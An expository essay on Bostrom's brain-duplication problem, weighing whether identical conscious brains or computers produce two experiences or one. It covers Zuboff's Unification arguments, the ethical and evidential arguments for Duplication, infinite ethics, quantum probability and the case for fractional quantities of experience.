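# Bostrom's brain-duplication problem: do identical copies multiply experience?

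## What Bostrom asked, and the ideas the question rests on

The brain-duplication problem is a question in the philosophy of mind about how to count experiences. If two conscious brains are exactly alike, do two experiences take place or only one? Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Quantity of experience* (2006) that there are two. He also argued that the number of experiences need not always be a whole number. The paper appeared in *Minds and Machines* (volume 16, pages 185 to 200).

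Bostrom's question is about phenomenal experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to have them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. Philosophers call the felt qualities of such experiences qualia.

### The two-brain case

Bostrom starts with two brains in the same physical state, matching down to the individual atoms. He supposes that each brain would have an experience if the other did not exist. Since the brains are physically alike, those experiences would be exactly alike. When both brains exist, there are either two experiences, one for each brain, or one experience with what Bostrom calls a "redundantly duplicated supervenience base", meaning that either brain alone would be enough to produce it.

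Bostrom's condition describes what each brain would do in the other's absence. This ensures that neither brain is defective or needs the other's help, but leaves open whether there is one experience or two. If he had stipulated that each brain has its own experience, he would have assumed the answer.

Bostrom names the two possible answers. Duplication is the thesis that when a conscious brain exists in two identical copies, there are two numerically distinct streams of experience. Unification is the opposing thesis that identical brains share a single experience with more than one physical basis. People on the two sides can agree about all the physical facts, including that two lumps of matter are going through exactly the same kind of process. They can also agree about how things feel. Neither subject could find the answer by introspection, because both brains would produce the same thoughts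 and reports whichever thesis were true.

Bostrom defends Duplication in the first part of the paper. In the longer second part, he considers systems that are only partly duplicated and argues that the quantity of experience can take fractional values. Quantity here means how much experience of a given kind there is, apart from how it feels, how intense it is and how long it lasts.

### Exact likeness and number

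The phrase "the same experience" is ambiguous. Two things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. Neighbours who drive the same car usually have two cars of one model, while a couple who drive the same car may share a single one. *Identity & identities* includes Leibniz's Law among the logical properties of numerical identity: if A and B are one and the same thing, then every truth about A is also a truth about B. Bostrom's brains are in different places, so by this law they are two brains. The law doesn't settle the number of experiences as easily, because someone who accepts Unification will hold that a single experience has a physical basis in both places, and won't grant that there is one experience here and another there.

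A related distinction is between a type, which is a repeatable pattern such as a novel, and a token, which is one instance of it, such as a printed copy. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, imagines leaving a note for his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if one counts types and four if one counts tokens, and both answers are correct. Similarly, pain is a type of mental state with many instances in different people and at different times. Everybody agrees that Bostrom's case involves one type of experience, but they disagree about how many tokens there are. Unification is therefore a much bolder claim than the truism that two identical brains have the same type of experience. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Replication Ethics* (2017), describes a strong form of Unification for emulations, which are computer runs that reproduce the activity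 of a brain. On this view, all the repeated emulations correspond to only one set of experiences, and so amount to one life. Kent grants that the idea may seem peculiar at first, but finds it consistent with some views of how conscious experience relates to matter.

A general theory of how mind depends on matter does not by itself decide the question. This dependence is usually called supervenience, and experience supervenes on the physical if there can be no difference in experience without a physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last microphysical detail. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas, but there are still two canvases.

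Supervenience is compatible with both Duplication and Unification. It implies that two physically identical brains cannot differ in what their experience is like, which is consistent with both views. The views differ over what happens when a copy is added to a world that contains one such brain. According to Duplication, the extra brain brings an extra experience; according to Unification, it brings none. The worlds with and without the copy differ physically, by a whole brain, so supervenience permits a difference in experience between them. It does not require one, because physical differences can exist without mental differences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a washing machine and a paper bag are mentally just alike, since neither has any mental properties.

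This is why Bostrom thinks that even someone who accepts supervenience has a further decision to make. The problem also arises for people who aren't materialists, because almost everyone accepts some version of the supervenience of the mental on the physical, including Cartesian dualists, who hold that mind and matter are distinct. Philosophers dispute how strong the connection is, in particular whether it holds in every possible world or only under the actual laws of nature.

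The forged painting supports Duplication only for someone who already thinks that experiences, like canvases, are concrete objects with their own locations. Nobody would claim that two matching canvases are one, but Liebesman points out that it is controversial whether mental states are concrete at all, even when the term refers to particular instances.

### Counting experiences and counting persons

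Bostrom separates his question from the better-known problem of personal identity, but one of the several questions under that label is close to his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls it the population question: what determines how many people there are at any one time? Some philosophers reject the obvious answer, that there are as many people as there are living human organisms. They argue, for example, that cutting the main connections between the two halves of a brain can leave two people sharing one organism.

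Bostrom is counting experiences, and he gives two possibilities to show that their number could differ from the number of persons. One person might have two subjectively indistinguishable experiences at the same time, or two persons might literally share one experience, such as a single headache rather than two of the same kind. The numbers would have to match only if every experience belonged to exactly one person and no person could have two exactly similar experiences at once. Bostrom assumes neither. He describes his topic as "qualia identity" and leaves the number of persons undecided.

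Patients with divided brains are a poor model for Bostrom's case. As he observes, people consider the possibility that these patients have two minds because the two hemispheres seem to have different experiences. His case has no such difference. Keeping the questions apart also matters for the history of the debate, because Arnold Zuboff, the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find, used it to support the claim that there is only one person in all conscious life.

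### Is the question only about words?

A reader who thinks that the physical facts are all the facts may suspect that nothing is left to dispute. Suppose two people know that a shelf holds only two copies of *Middlemarch*. If one says there is one book on it and the other says two, they do not seriously disagree, because they are counting in different ways. Perhaps "one experience" and "two experiences" are likewise two descriptions of the same pair of brains. Bostrom expects this response from what he calls a "hardcore physicalist", who would dismiss the question as merely terminological.

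He replies by connecting the question to others that nobody could settle by choosing a way of speaking. Suppose someone is thinking of copying a brain that is in severe pain. There is a strong moral reason not to make the copy if it would add another painful experience, but that reason disappears if it would add nothing to the pain that exists. The person deciding needs to know which is right, and a convention about the word "experience" will not help. The second connection is to the theory of evidence. In a Big World, a universe so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it, whether an observation counts as evidence may depend on whether repeated experiences add to the total. Bostrom later uses both connections to argue for Duplication, but here he uses them only to give the thesis some content.

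Bostrom replies cautiously that the content of Duplication "might in part be constituted by" its implications for ethics and for the theory of evidence. The caution is needed because the ethical implication does not follow from the number of experiences alone. *Replication Ethics* also describes a position on which repeated emulations are distinct lives but there is no value in repeating them. Someone who holds it agrees with Bostrom about how many experiences there are but disagrees about what the extra ones are worth. So the step from "there are two pains" to "there is more reason to prevent them" requires a further premise, that each instance of a pain matters. Most people would accept this premise for ordinary pains in different people, but anyone who rejects it for exact copies will need another reason, most obviously the connection with evidence, to think that the dispute over Duplication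 has substance.

### Minds as running programs

After defending Duplication, Bostrom assumes computationalism to simplify the discussion. In the weak form he uses, this is the claim that a sufficiently powerful digital computer running a suitable and very complex program would in fact have experiences. The words "in fact", which were missing from an earlier draft, keep the claim modest. Bostrom explains in the published version that the link between program and experience need not hold by definition or in every possible world, so a law of nature would be enough. Even a dualist could accept this. Campero and colleagues note that the philosopher of mind David Chalmers has argued that the right computational organisation might suffice for consciousness as a matter of law even if dualism is true.

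The assumption remains contested. Campero and colleagues classify 14 challenges to the idea that digital systems could be conscious, and disagree among themselves about how good the arguments are. But Bostrom's case for Duplication does not depend on this assumption, and he notes that one could rewrite his later computer examples with brains in vats.

If running a program can produce experience, it matters what counts as running one. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the program it runs implementation, and a loose definition counts far too many systems as running programs. On the simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to Hilary Putnam, a system implements a program if its physical states can be matched with the program's states so that the physical changes mirror the changes in the program.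 For example, a rock warming in the morning sun might go from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 are matched with the symbol 0, and T+1 and T+3 with the symbol 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101. By this standard, it has implemented a device that switches back and forth between two states.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that such a match captures only what happened on one occasion. A genuine implementation also has to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise. He proposed that there must be a mapping f from physical states to the program's formal states that meets the following condition:

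for every transition P → Q in the program, if the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = P, this causes it to pass into a state q with f(q) = Q.

The condition has to hold however the system came to be in state p, and it covers transitions that never occur on a given run. If the program includes a step from C to D, the system must be one that would have gone to D had it been in C, even if it never was. The rock doesn't meet the condition, because a rock at temperature T in the evening may well cool down. Chalmers found that the condition was still too easy to meet for programs without inputs, since any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can meet it. His full account therefore also requires each component of the program to have its own physical part.

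The counterfactual approach creates a problem for explaining experience in terms of programs. Experience seems to depend on what a system actually does, but the counterfactuals may depend on parts that sit idle throughout the run. If an idle part is removed, the system may no longer implement the program, even though its activity is unchanged. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, responds by defining implementation in terms of dispositions. On his account, each step must be the exercise of one of the system's dispositions, as when a logic gate gives a certain output because it is disposed to respond to its input that way. A system can then implement a program as it runs on some inputs without the extra structure needed for the others. The rock fails this test too, because the sun drives its changes. Bostrom, who worked from a 2004 draft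 by Klein, does not choose between the accounts. He reasons mainly with counterfactuals and checks that dispositions give the same result.

Computers also make exact copies of a mind easier to imagine. Two living brains in different rooms would receive different light and sound, so they would probably not stay alike for long. Bostrom removes this source of difference by simulating the surroundings along with the brain, in a single program that needs no outside input. Two identical computers then run the program from the same starting state. Because the computers are deterministic, the complete state of each machine at one moment fixes its state at the next, so the two runs never differ. Bostrom suggests that this might be the most practical way for an advanced civilisation to duplicate a brain.

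The two machines run in sync, though nothing connects them. They are counterfactually independent, meaning that changing the input to one would not change the other's behaviour. If a programmer turned the simulated sky grey in one computer, the sky in the other would stay blue.

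## Two experiences or one: the arguments on each side

### Zuboff's exchanged brains

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff makes the fullest case for a single experience in *One Self* (1990). He imagines that a mad scientist has taken the brain from your head and put it at one end of an operating table, with an exact duplicate at the other end. Electrodes feed both brains the signals that yours would have received if it had stayed in your head, so it seems to you that nothing has happened. Most people would say that there are two subjects with two experiences, just as two matching ashtrays on a coffee table are two objects.

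The scientist then swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, so quickly that the swap doesn't affect either brain's activity. Zuboff thinks it would be unnatural to say that you have moved to the other end of the table with that quarter. A quarter of you can't have moved either, because a subject, unlike a brain, does not come in fractions. So you are still wholly where you were. The same reasoning applies to the second, third and fourth quarters. After the last swap, the two brains have exchanged all their matter, but you have not moved.

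But the scientist could have reached the same arrangement by physically swapping the two brains, and then most people would say that you had changed ends. The two outcomes differ only in how they came about, and Zuboff finds it implausible that this difference alone could determine where you are. He concludes that there was only ever one subject with one experience, present in both brains, so neither procedure moves anyone.

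Zuboff explains how identical brains could share one experience by comparing an experience to a novel. A bookshop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has one novel on its shelf, with one Huckleberry Finn in it. Destroying one copy leaves the novel in the shop. Cutting both copies down the spine and swapping their first halves, as Zuboff has done during talks, doesn't change the novel either. He proposes that what we call a particular experience is really a detailed type. On his view, the feeling that it is happening here, now and to me is part of that type, like the setting of a story, and is equally present wherever the type occurs.

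Zuboff goes on to argue for what he calls universalism, the much larger claim that there is only one person in all conscious life. He supposes that the two brains stop being alike, so that one registers a jab in the back and the other a familiar voice. In his view, the same subject has both experiences because both have the immediacy, common to all experience, that makes an experience feel like one's own. Unification concerns only brains in the same state. Someone can hold that two exactly similar headaches are one headache and still think that your headache and my toothache belong to different people, so an objection to universalism is not automatically an objection to Unification.

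*The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) reports another argument for Unification. On this argument, if everything that gives rise to the experience is the same in a person and in a copy, they must have one and the same experience, which is lived through only once. But exact likeness does not establish numerical identity, since a perfect forgery and its original are still two canvases. The argument also needs the premise that experiences have no location or owner that could tell two perfect matches apart, and a believer in Duplication would deny it.

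### Two streams throughout

Bostrom replies to Zuboff that the exchange is no problem for Duplication. At every moment there is a lump of brain matter at each end of the table, and an experience supervenes on each lump, so there are two streams throughout. There are two streams whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged all their matter.

Zuboff's exchange puzzle is about which of the later subjects is you, and either answer leaves two subjects. If someone exchanged the material of two ashtrays chip by chip, people might disagree at the end about which was which, but nobody would conclude that there had been only one ashtray all along. Zuboff would object that a subject, unlike an ashtray, can't be a mixture. That may show that there must be a definite answer about where you are, but it doesn't reduce the number of experiences.

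Bostrom's reply doesn't answer the novel comparison, which he does not discuss. It assumes that each lump of matter has a separate experience, which is a mistake if experiences are types. However, the comparison shows at most that Unification makes sense, and Zuboff himself introduces it as a possibility. A defender of Duplication can say that an experience is more like a reading of a novel than like the novel, and that two people who read *Huckleberry Finn* on the same evening, turning every page together, carry out two readings.

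Zuboff has a separate, statistical argument that the particular matter is irrelevant. Suppose your mother wakes you to fetch *Huckleberry Finn* because one of your two aunts has phoned the bookshop and found a copy. Aunt Bella would have asked whether the shop had a copy anywhere, while Aunt Tilly would have asked only whether the book nearest the phone was one. Bella was much more likely to find a copy, so you should infer that she called. Similarly, on the ordinary view you exist only because a certain pattern happened to form in particular matter, while on Zuboff's view any matter with the pattern would have been enough. He thinks your existence is strong evidence for his view.

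Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* mentions the obvious objection that only those who come into existence can wonder at their luck. Zuboff replied that, on the ordinary view, it would still have been far more probable that someone else existed instead of you. Either way, the argument is about the conditions for your existence, which do not determine how many experiences there are. Even if you were present in both brains, you might be one person having two indistinguishable experiences at once, a possibility that Bostrom leaves open.

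Zuboff returned to the subject in his book *Finding Myself* (2025). In the excerpt on Closer To Truth, he again imagines duplicates trading parts and argues from improbability, but he does not answer Bostrom's point that two streams could exist throughout.

### Pain that already exists elsewhere

Bostrom begins his argument with a brain in severe pain. If Unification were true, copying that brain would add no pain to the world. Neither would putting an existing brain into a painful state that another brain is already in, so a torturer would add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state happened to exist somewhere. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that such a coincidence could make torture less wrong or not wrong at all, and he counts this as a reason to accept Duplication.

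Bostrom then applies the argument to the universe we may actually live in. Suppose the universe is infinite, and random processes have some chance, however small, of producing a human brain in any given state. Then every possible human brain state occurs somewhere, with probability one, whatever we do. If Unification is true, the experiences that go with those states exist anyway, so nobody can cause pain, pleasure or any other experience. Bostrom finds it much more plausible that we can influence what experiences there are.

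The argument relies on exact repetition, which an infinite universe might not provide. Knutzen points out in *Every History* that classical physics lets the states of matter vary continuously, so near repeats are certain but exact ones are not. One argument from quantum physics implies exact repeats, because it allows only finitely many distinct histories in any finite region. But Bostrom may not need brains that match atom for atom, since two brains could differ in microscopic details that don't affect experience.

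Both of these arguments infer a fact about minds from an unwelcome moral result. In *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a message to an online discussion list, Marchal (2008) called the Big World argument "wishful thinking", but accepted Bostrom's defence of Duplication as valid on physicalist assumptions. The complaint is fair if the number of experiences is an ordinary matter of fact, since our actions may in fact be unimportant. Bostrom can reply that its ethical implications are part of what Duplication means, so moral judgements do bear on whether to accept it. That reply would make Duplication partly a claim about what matters, and less of a discovery about brains.

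One can also question the moral premise. Bostrom writes that there would seem to be no moral objection to making the copy if it added no pain, but he then qualifies this with "at least on hedonistic grounds", meaning grounds of pain and pleasure. Torture could be wrong on other grounds. Bostrom allows that two persons might literally share one experience, so making the copy might add a victim even if it added no pain.

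### Adding one pain to infinitely many

An infinite universe creates a difficulty for Duplication too. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, considers a world with infinitely many joys and infinitely many sorrows, each of at least some minimum size. Such a world contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad. In the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding a finite amount to an infinite one changes nothing:

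ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀

where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of counting numbers. One more pain therefore leaves the total amount of pain exactly as it was. Bostrom calls the result "infinitarian paralysis". If the right action is the one that produces the best total, it makes no moral difference whether someone causes a holocaust or prevents one.

In a Big World, if Duplication is true, we can cause a new pain but can't increase the total amount of pain. Duplication still has an advantage over Unification, because there is at least a new painful event to object to. But this is a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom's 2006 argument seemed to support. Anyone who wants the total to matter has to change how they add up value.

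Bostrom examines several changes and finds problems with all of them. One change uses value-density, the average value per unit of space and time. A single person almost certainly can't alter the average over an infinite universe, and rearranging people could count as improving the world even if it made none of them better off. Another uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that grow when something is added. If everyone in an endless line has one unit of well-being, the total is an infinite number ω, and raising one person from one unit to three makes it ω + 2. But the totals can depend on how people are arranged, and in some cases on an arbitrary mathematical choice.

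A simpler approach is to evaluate only the changes our actions cause. Bostrom objects that we would then have to do good even when it did not make the world better, and that the calculation breaks down if there is any chance of affecting infinitely many beings. Tarsney and Wilkinson are more hopeful in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, arguing that many ways of extending ethics to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed. They agree, though, that possible infinite effects remain an unsolved problem.

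This approach suits Duplication, because a new instance of pain is a change that someone has caused. But if ethics may focus on one region, a defender of Unification can also focus on the experiences that have a physical basis there. Torture would give a pain a physical basis in our region that it would otherwise lack, even if the same pain already had others in remote galaxies. This reply considerably weakens the Big World argument, but it doesn't help with two copies in neighbouring rooms, where Unification still implies that torturing the second adds no pain.

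### Dependence on distant brains

Bostrom also appeals to intuition. If Unification were true, he says, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that no other brain is ever in. At 10:34 it might stop because it had entered a series of states that had already occurred elsewhere. Whether your brain produced experience would depend on brains in galaxies with no causal connection to ours, or on brains that existed millions of years ago. Even if you poked your finger with a needle, it would be an open question whether you had created a painful experience.

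The example makes Unification sound stranger than it needs to be. Under Bostrom's definition, Unification gives one experience several physical bases, and your brain would be one of them at 10:34 just as it was at 10:32. You would stay conscious, and the needle would hurt. The change would be in whether the experience would have existed without your brain. Similarly, whether a printer who produces a copy of a novel has brought that novel into the world depends on whether other copies exist, perhaps very far away. It is still odd to think of one's own pain like this, but the oddity comes from the idea that experiences are types, which Zuboff already accepts.

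### Learning from observation

The remaining argument concerns evidence and does not rely on moral judgements. In a Big World, some observers misread their instruments or hallucinate, so every possible observation occurs whatever the facts are. Bostrom argues that observations can still be evidence because different theories predict different frequencies of observations. If the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, has a temperature of 2.7 K (kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero), nearly everyone who measures it gets 2.7 K, and only the rare observer who is deceived in some way gets 3.1 K.

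The following illustrative figures assume that one reading in a thousand is wrong and that each reading can be experienced in 500 distinguishable ways, all of which occur somewhere no matter which temperature is correct.

| | If the temperature is 2.7 K | If the temperature is 3.1 K |
|---|---|---|
| Observers per million who read 2.7 | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Observers per million who read 3.1 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
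| Distinct experiences of reading 2.7 | 500 | 500 |
| Distinct experiences of reading 3.1 | 500 | 500 |

Suppose you read 2.7 and treat your observation as a random draw from all such observations. If you count every occurrence, the chance of drawing a 2.7 is 0.999 at a temperature of 2.7 K and 0.001 at 3.1 K, so the reading is evidence for 2.7 K by 999 to 1. If you count each distinct experience once, as Unification requires, the chance is one half in both cases, so the reading isn't evidence for either temperature.

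The argument does not require equal numbers of distinct experiences for each reading. If there were 800 ways of experiencing a reading of 2.7 and only 200 of experiencing 3.1, the chance of drawing a 2.7 would be 0.8 at either temperature. Drawing one would therefore not favor either temperature because, as Bostrom explains, a frequency is evidence only if it varies with the hypotheses under test.

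Defenders of Unification cannot easily reply that you should ignore these other observers and consider how reliable your own instrument is. On their view, the single experience of reading 2.7 has physical bases in front of both working and faulty instruments, and none of them is uniquely yours. They should therefore find evidence harder to explain than the wrongness of torture. The argument assumes a Big World and a particular way of connecting evidence with frequency, and Bostrom accepts that a believer in Unification might find another way to answer it.

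### Weighting an experience by how often it occurs

The most promising solution is to give each experience a weight. There would be one experience of reading 2.7 in a given way, but it would count for more the more often it occurred. In the example, if the temperature is 2.7 K, the experiences of reading 2.7 have a combined weight of 0.999 and those of reading 3.1 have a weight of 0.001, which restores the advantage of 999 to 1. Marchal similarly suggested that ethics survives in a world where every experience occurs, because some histories are relatively common and others rare.

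Weighting works less well for ethics than for evidence. The frequency of readings depends on the temperature, so the weights provide evidence about it. But one person's choice does not change frequencies across an infinite universe. Knutzen imagines someone deciding whether to help a person called Ayumi, when two-thirds of the agent's duplicates help their own Ayumis. The laws of physics explain that proportion, and it stays at two-thirds whatever this agent does. Helping affects Ayumi and local history, but not the overall pattern across the universe. The same limit applies to Duplication, because counting every occurrence separately does not give anyone influence over the proportion either.

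Bostrom discusses a way around this that he calls "class action". An agent would evaluate the combined effect of what all its copies do, as they are likely to decide alike. Together, the copies could change the average well-being of an infinite universe. A defender of weighted Unification could use this idea too, because it requires only that the copies' actions are correlated.

A more basic worry is what the weights measure. If they measure amounts of experience, then copying a brain does produce more experience, and weighted Unification is hard to tell apart from Duplication. By Bostrom's own test, two theses with the same consequences for ethics and evidence may differ only in wording. If the weights measure something else, their defender has to explain why a feeling that exists only once should matter more because more brains underlie it.

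### Copies and quantum probability

A similar question about weights arises in physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. Suppose an experimenter, Alice, measures a particle and can get either 0 or 1. Afterwards the combined state of Alice and the particle might be

√(2/3) |0, and Alice sees 0⟩ + √(1/3) |1, and Alice sees 1⟩

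The Born rule says to square the number in front of each outcome to get its probability, which here gives two-thirds and one-third. Experiments support the rule extremely well. But both outcomes are certain to happen, with one Alice in each branch, so supporters of the interpretation have to explain where the probabilities come from.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, argues that two of the most appealing explanations conflict with ignoring copies. It discusses the view that the number of physical copies of an experience cannot matter because it is not well defined, partly because it is unclear how many minds result from slicing every component of a computer in two. Unification gives a definite answer, "one", but it also implies that extra copies add no experience.

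One explanation, by Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, concerns the moment after the measurement when both Alices are still in the same conscious state. Each can ask which branch she is in, and Sebens and Carroll argue that her confidence should follow the Born rule. They build on the idea that a person can be uncertain which of several copies he or she is. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), argued that if Dr. Evil learns of an exact duplicate, he should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original. Someone who thinks two copies share a single experience can say that there is no further fact to be uncertain about, which would remove the uncertainty that Sebens and Carroll's explanation depends on.

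The other explanation, by the physicist David Deutsch, uses principles of rational choice. The LessWrong essay applies the same reasoning to twelve ordinary computers in one conscious state. Let V(x₁, x₂) be the value, to that conscious mind, of giving six computers a reward x₁ and the other six x₂. Suppose that adding k to both rewards adds k to the value, that reversing the signs of the rewards reverses the sign of the value, and that swapping the two groups changes nothing. Choosing k = −x₁ − x₂ gives

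V(x₁, x₂) − x₁ − x₂ = V(−x₂, −x₁) = −V(x₁, x₂)

and so V(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂). Further steps extend the result to unequal groups. Giving a reward x to eight of the twelve is then worth ⅔x, while giving it to six is worth ½x.

A person who ignores copies, counting only distinct experiences, must value the two options equally as long as everyone who receives the reward stays in the same state. That person has to reject the argument for computers, and it would be strange to accept it for branches. They would most likely reject the assumption that adding a later gamble doesn't change the total value if the gamble is worth nothing to anyone who takes part. On their view, the gamble does matter because it splits one group into two, which changes the number of distinct experiences.

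The conflict with these two explanations does not show that many-worlds and Unification are inconsistent. The LessWrong essay considers whether the Born rule might come from counting distinct experiences instead, but a simple count gives the wrong answer. After N measurements there are 2ᴺ possible sequences of results, and when N is large, most contain about as many 0s as 1s, whereas the Born rule predicts twice as many 0s. Other quantum events also split Alice into different versions and could change the count, but there is no obvious reason they would change it by the right amount.

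Simple counting fails for Duplication as well. There is one Alice in each branch, so counting copies gives odds of one to one even when the quantum probabilities are unequal. A believer in Duplication who accepts many-worlds therefore also needs weights that are not numbers of copies. Bostrom suggests in *Infinite Ethics* that the ethical significance of each branch should depend on its squared amplitude. Quantum mechanics supplies that weight, but a defender of weighted Unification needs some other justification for weighting ordinary brains in separate rooms.

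## How one mind becomes two, and whether there can be a fraction of an experience

### Splitting a wire

If copying a conscious brain adds an experience, there should be an answer to the question of when the new experience begins. Bostrom looks for that moment in a computer made of copper wires, which runs a mind together with its simulated surroundings. He turns it into two computers in four steps, described here for a single wire:

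1. Signals pass along an ordinary wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves of the wire far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each has the original current and voltage.

The same procedure works for memory registers and logic gates. There is one stream of experience at the start and, given Duplication, two at the end. Imagining a plane doesn't change a wire, so the doubling can't happen at step 2. Step 4 only moves apart two conductors that already work separately. Bostrom concludes that the doubling happens at step 3, when the insulation goes in.

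The insulation changes what would happen in other circumstances. Before step 3, if something blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would flow around the block through the lower half. After step 3 it could not, and each half would respond to its own inputs whatever the other half received. Bostrom infers that the number of minds depends on something like this counterfactual independence. Klein's dispositional account gives the same result, because the halves have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal until the sheet divides them.

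The conclusion is odd, because no current was crossing the plane anyway. The same signals flow before and after step 3, yet afterwards there is a second experience. Campero and colleagues ask whether the insulation is needed at all. If the whole wire carries the right pattern of signals, so does each half. Then the undivided computer already had two experiences, or many more if we divide it more finely. Bostrom can reply that half a wire is not a separate part of a computer until it can behave differently from the other half. This limits the number of experiences, but only by making it depend on things that never happen during the run.

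### Two ways to insulate gradually

The insulation could also be added gradually, and Bostrom finds that the result depends on how. One way is to insulate more and more components. Suppose engineers first duplicate a single logic gate, so that two gates work side by side and their outputs join before reaching the next component. This adds no experience, because one gate's operation is far too simple to produce any. The engineers then extend the duplicated section to two gates, and eventually to a large part of the circuit, with the two copies running separately for many clock cycles.

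At some point the extra circuitry does enough to produce an experience of its own. Bostrom's test is whether it would have produced that experience if it had existed alone. There might then be two experiences of a colour but only one of the accompanying sounds. Only part of the stream is duplicated, but each experience in it still occurs a whole number of times.

The other way is to insulate every component at once, starting with a sheet too thin to block any current and slowly thickening it. Bostrom models the leaky sheet as a set of random switches, each letting a signal across with probability P. There is one computer when P is 1 and two when P is 0. If the switches are set once and stay fixed, this is the earlier case again, and we only need to see which parts of the circuit are cut off from each other.

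Counting experiences is harder when the switches keep resetting and P is high. The two halves will normally exchange signals all the time and act as one computer. But on an extremely rare run, every switch might by chance block every signal, so that the halves work separately. One could say that there are then two experiences, since the halves were in fact insulated. Bostrom also considers the view that a system must be fairly reliable to count as running a program, and that otherwise it only mimics one by accident. Reliability is a matter of degree, so duplication might be too. This raises the puzzling possibility of, for example, 1.78 identical experiences.

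### The unreliable computer

The puzzle remains even if we reject Duplication, because Bostrom can produce it with a single computer built from unreliable parts. It will usually fail, but occasionally it will go through exactly the states the program requires. Whether it has then run the program depends on why its parts gave the right outputs.

Suppose each part has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables. If no core was disabled during the run, Bostrom is willing to say the program ran, because every part did what it was disposed to do. If some cores were disabled but the random outputs happened to be correct, the machine only mimicked the program.

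The hard case is a machine whose parts are probabilistic by nature, with no core to disable. An ordinary AND-gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Bostrom describes one that gives the correct output with probability 0.99, whatever the inputs. The chance that 1,000 such operations all match the program is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one run in 23,000. A program for a mind would need far more operations, so nobody should expect to see a lucky run. The thought experiment requires only that one is possible.

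A gate whose core works 98% of the time, and which otherwise tosses a fair coin, is right 99% of the time, because half the tosses come out right. An observer who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell it apart from a gate that is probabilistic by nature and also right 99% of the time. With the coin-tossing gates, there is always a fact about whether any core failed, and among runs of 1,000 operations that match the program, only about one in 26,000 is free of failures. With the gates that are probabilistic by nature, there is no such fact to decide whether the program really ran.

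Bostrom imagines a series of computers, each slightly less reliable than the one before, that all happen to go through the same states. The first is perfectly reliable and runs a program. The last produces outputs unrelated to its inputs, so he says it doesn't run the program at all. Computers near the start must count as running it, because real computers run programs even though their parts are imperfect.

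He then asks what happens to the experience in between, and concludes that its amount falls smoothly while its character stays the same. A machine partway along might produce 0.85 of a mind. The experience can't disappear piece by piece, because all the parts are equally unreliable and there is no reason for any one piece to go first. It is also implausible that the whole experience vanishes at some exact point when the parts become infinitesimally less reliable. Bostrom hesitates to call this quantity "intensity", because a less intense pain would feel different, whereas 0.85 of a pain feels the same as a whole one.

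Someone could resist this by rejecting what Bostrom says about the last computer. If experience depends only on what a system actually does, the random machine has the full experience, because it goes through the same states as the reliable one. The experience then doesn't fade along the series. But random noise would then be a mind whenever it happened to follow the right pattern. The insulation in the copper wire would also make no difference, so the doubling there would need another explanation.

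### A fraction without a formula

Bostrom fixes the two ends of the scale and says that the quantity varies smoothly between them, but he gives no formula for it. Let p be the probability that a part gives the correct output, so that p is 1 for a perfect part and ½ for one that works by pure chance, and let n be the number of operations. Here are two illustrative rules that meet his requirements:

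quantity = 2p − 1

quantity = (2p − 1)ⁿ

For Bostrom's gate, 2p − 1 is 0.98. Over a run of 1,000 operations, the first rule gives 0.98 of an experience, while the second gives 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000000002, which is smaller by a factor of more than 500 million.

Neither rule is obviously right. The first doesn't account for how the machine almost never gets through even 1,000 operations correctly. The second is the chance that no core would fail in the coin-tossing version, which seems relevant, but it gives very low scores to long runs. A machine that makes one error in a trillion operations would score practically zero on a run of a thousand trillion, although Bostrom assumes that such small imperfections hardly matter. His argument may show that there is a quantity between 0 and 1, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a particular machine has 0.85 of a mind or almost none.

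### Fractional or indeterminate?

One objection to fractional experience is that an experience either occurs or doesn't. Bostrom answers that the physical basis changes gradually, so it would be arbitrary for the experience to change suddenly. He adds that Duplication already rules out an all-or-nothing view, because an experience may exist in one, two or more copies. This second answer is weaker, because the fact that a shelf can hold one or two copies of a novel doesn't mean it can hold 0.85 of a copy.

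A more serious alternative is that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer runs the program, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Bostrom replies that we could then refine our ordinary concept of the number of minds to allow fractions, which would let us state definite truths where the old concept was too imprecise. But a refinement is partly a choice, and both rules above would be refinements. Unless something favours one of them, it is still indeterminate which fraction is correct.

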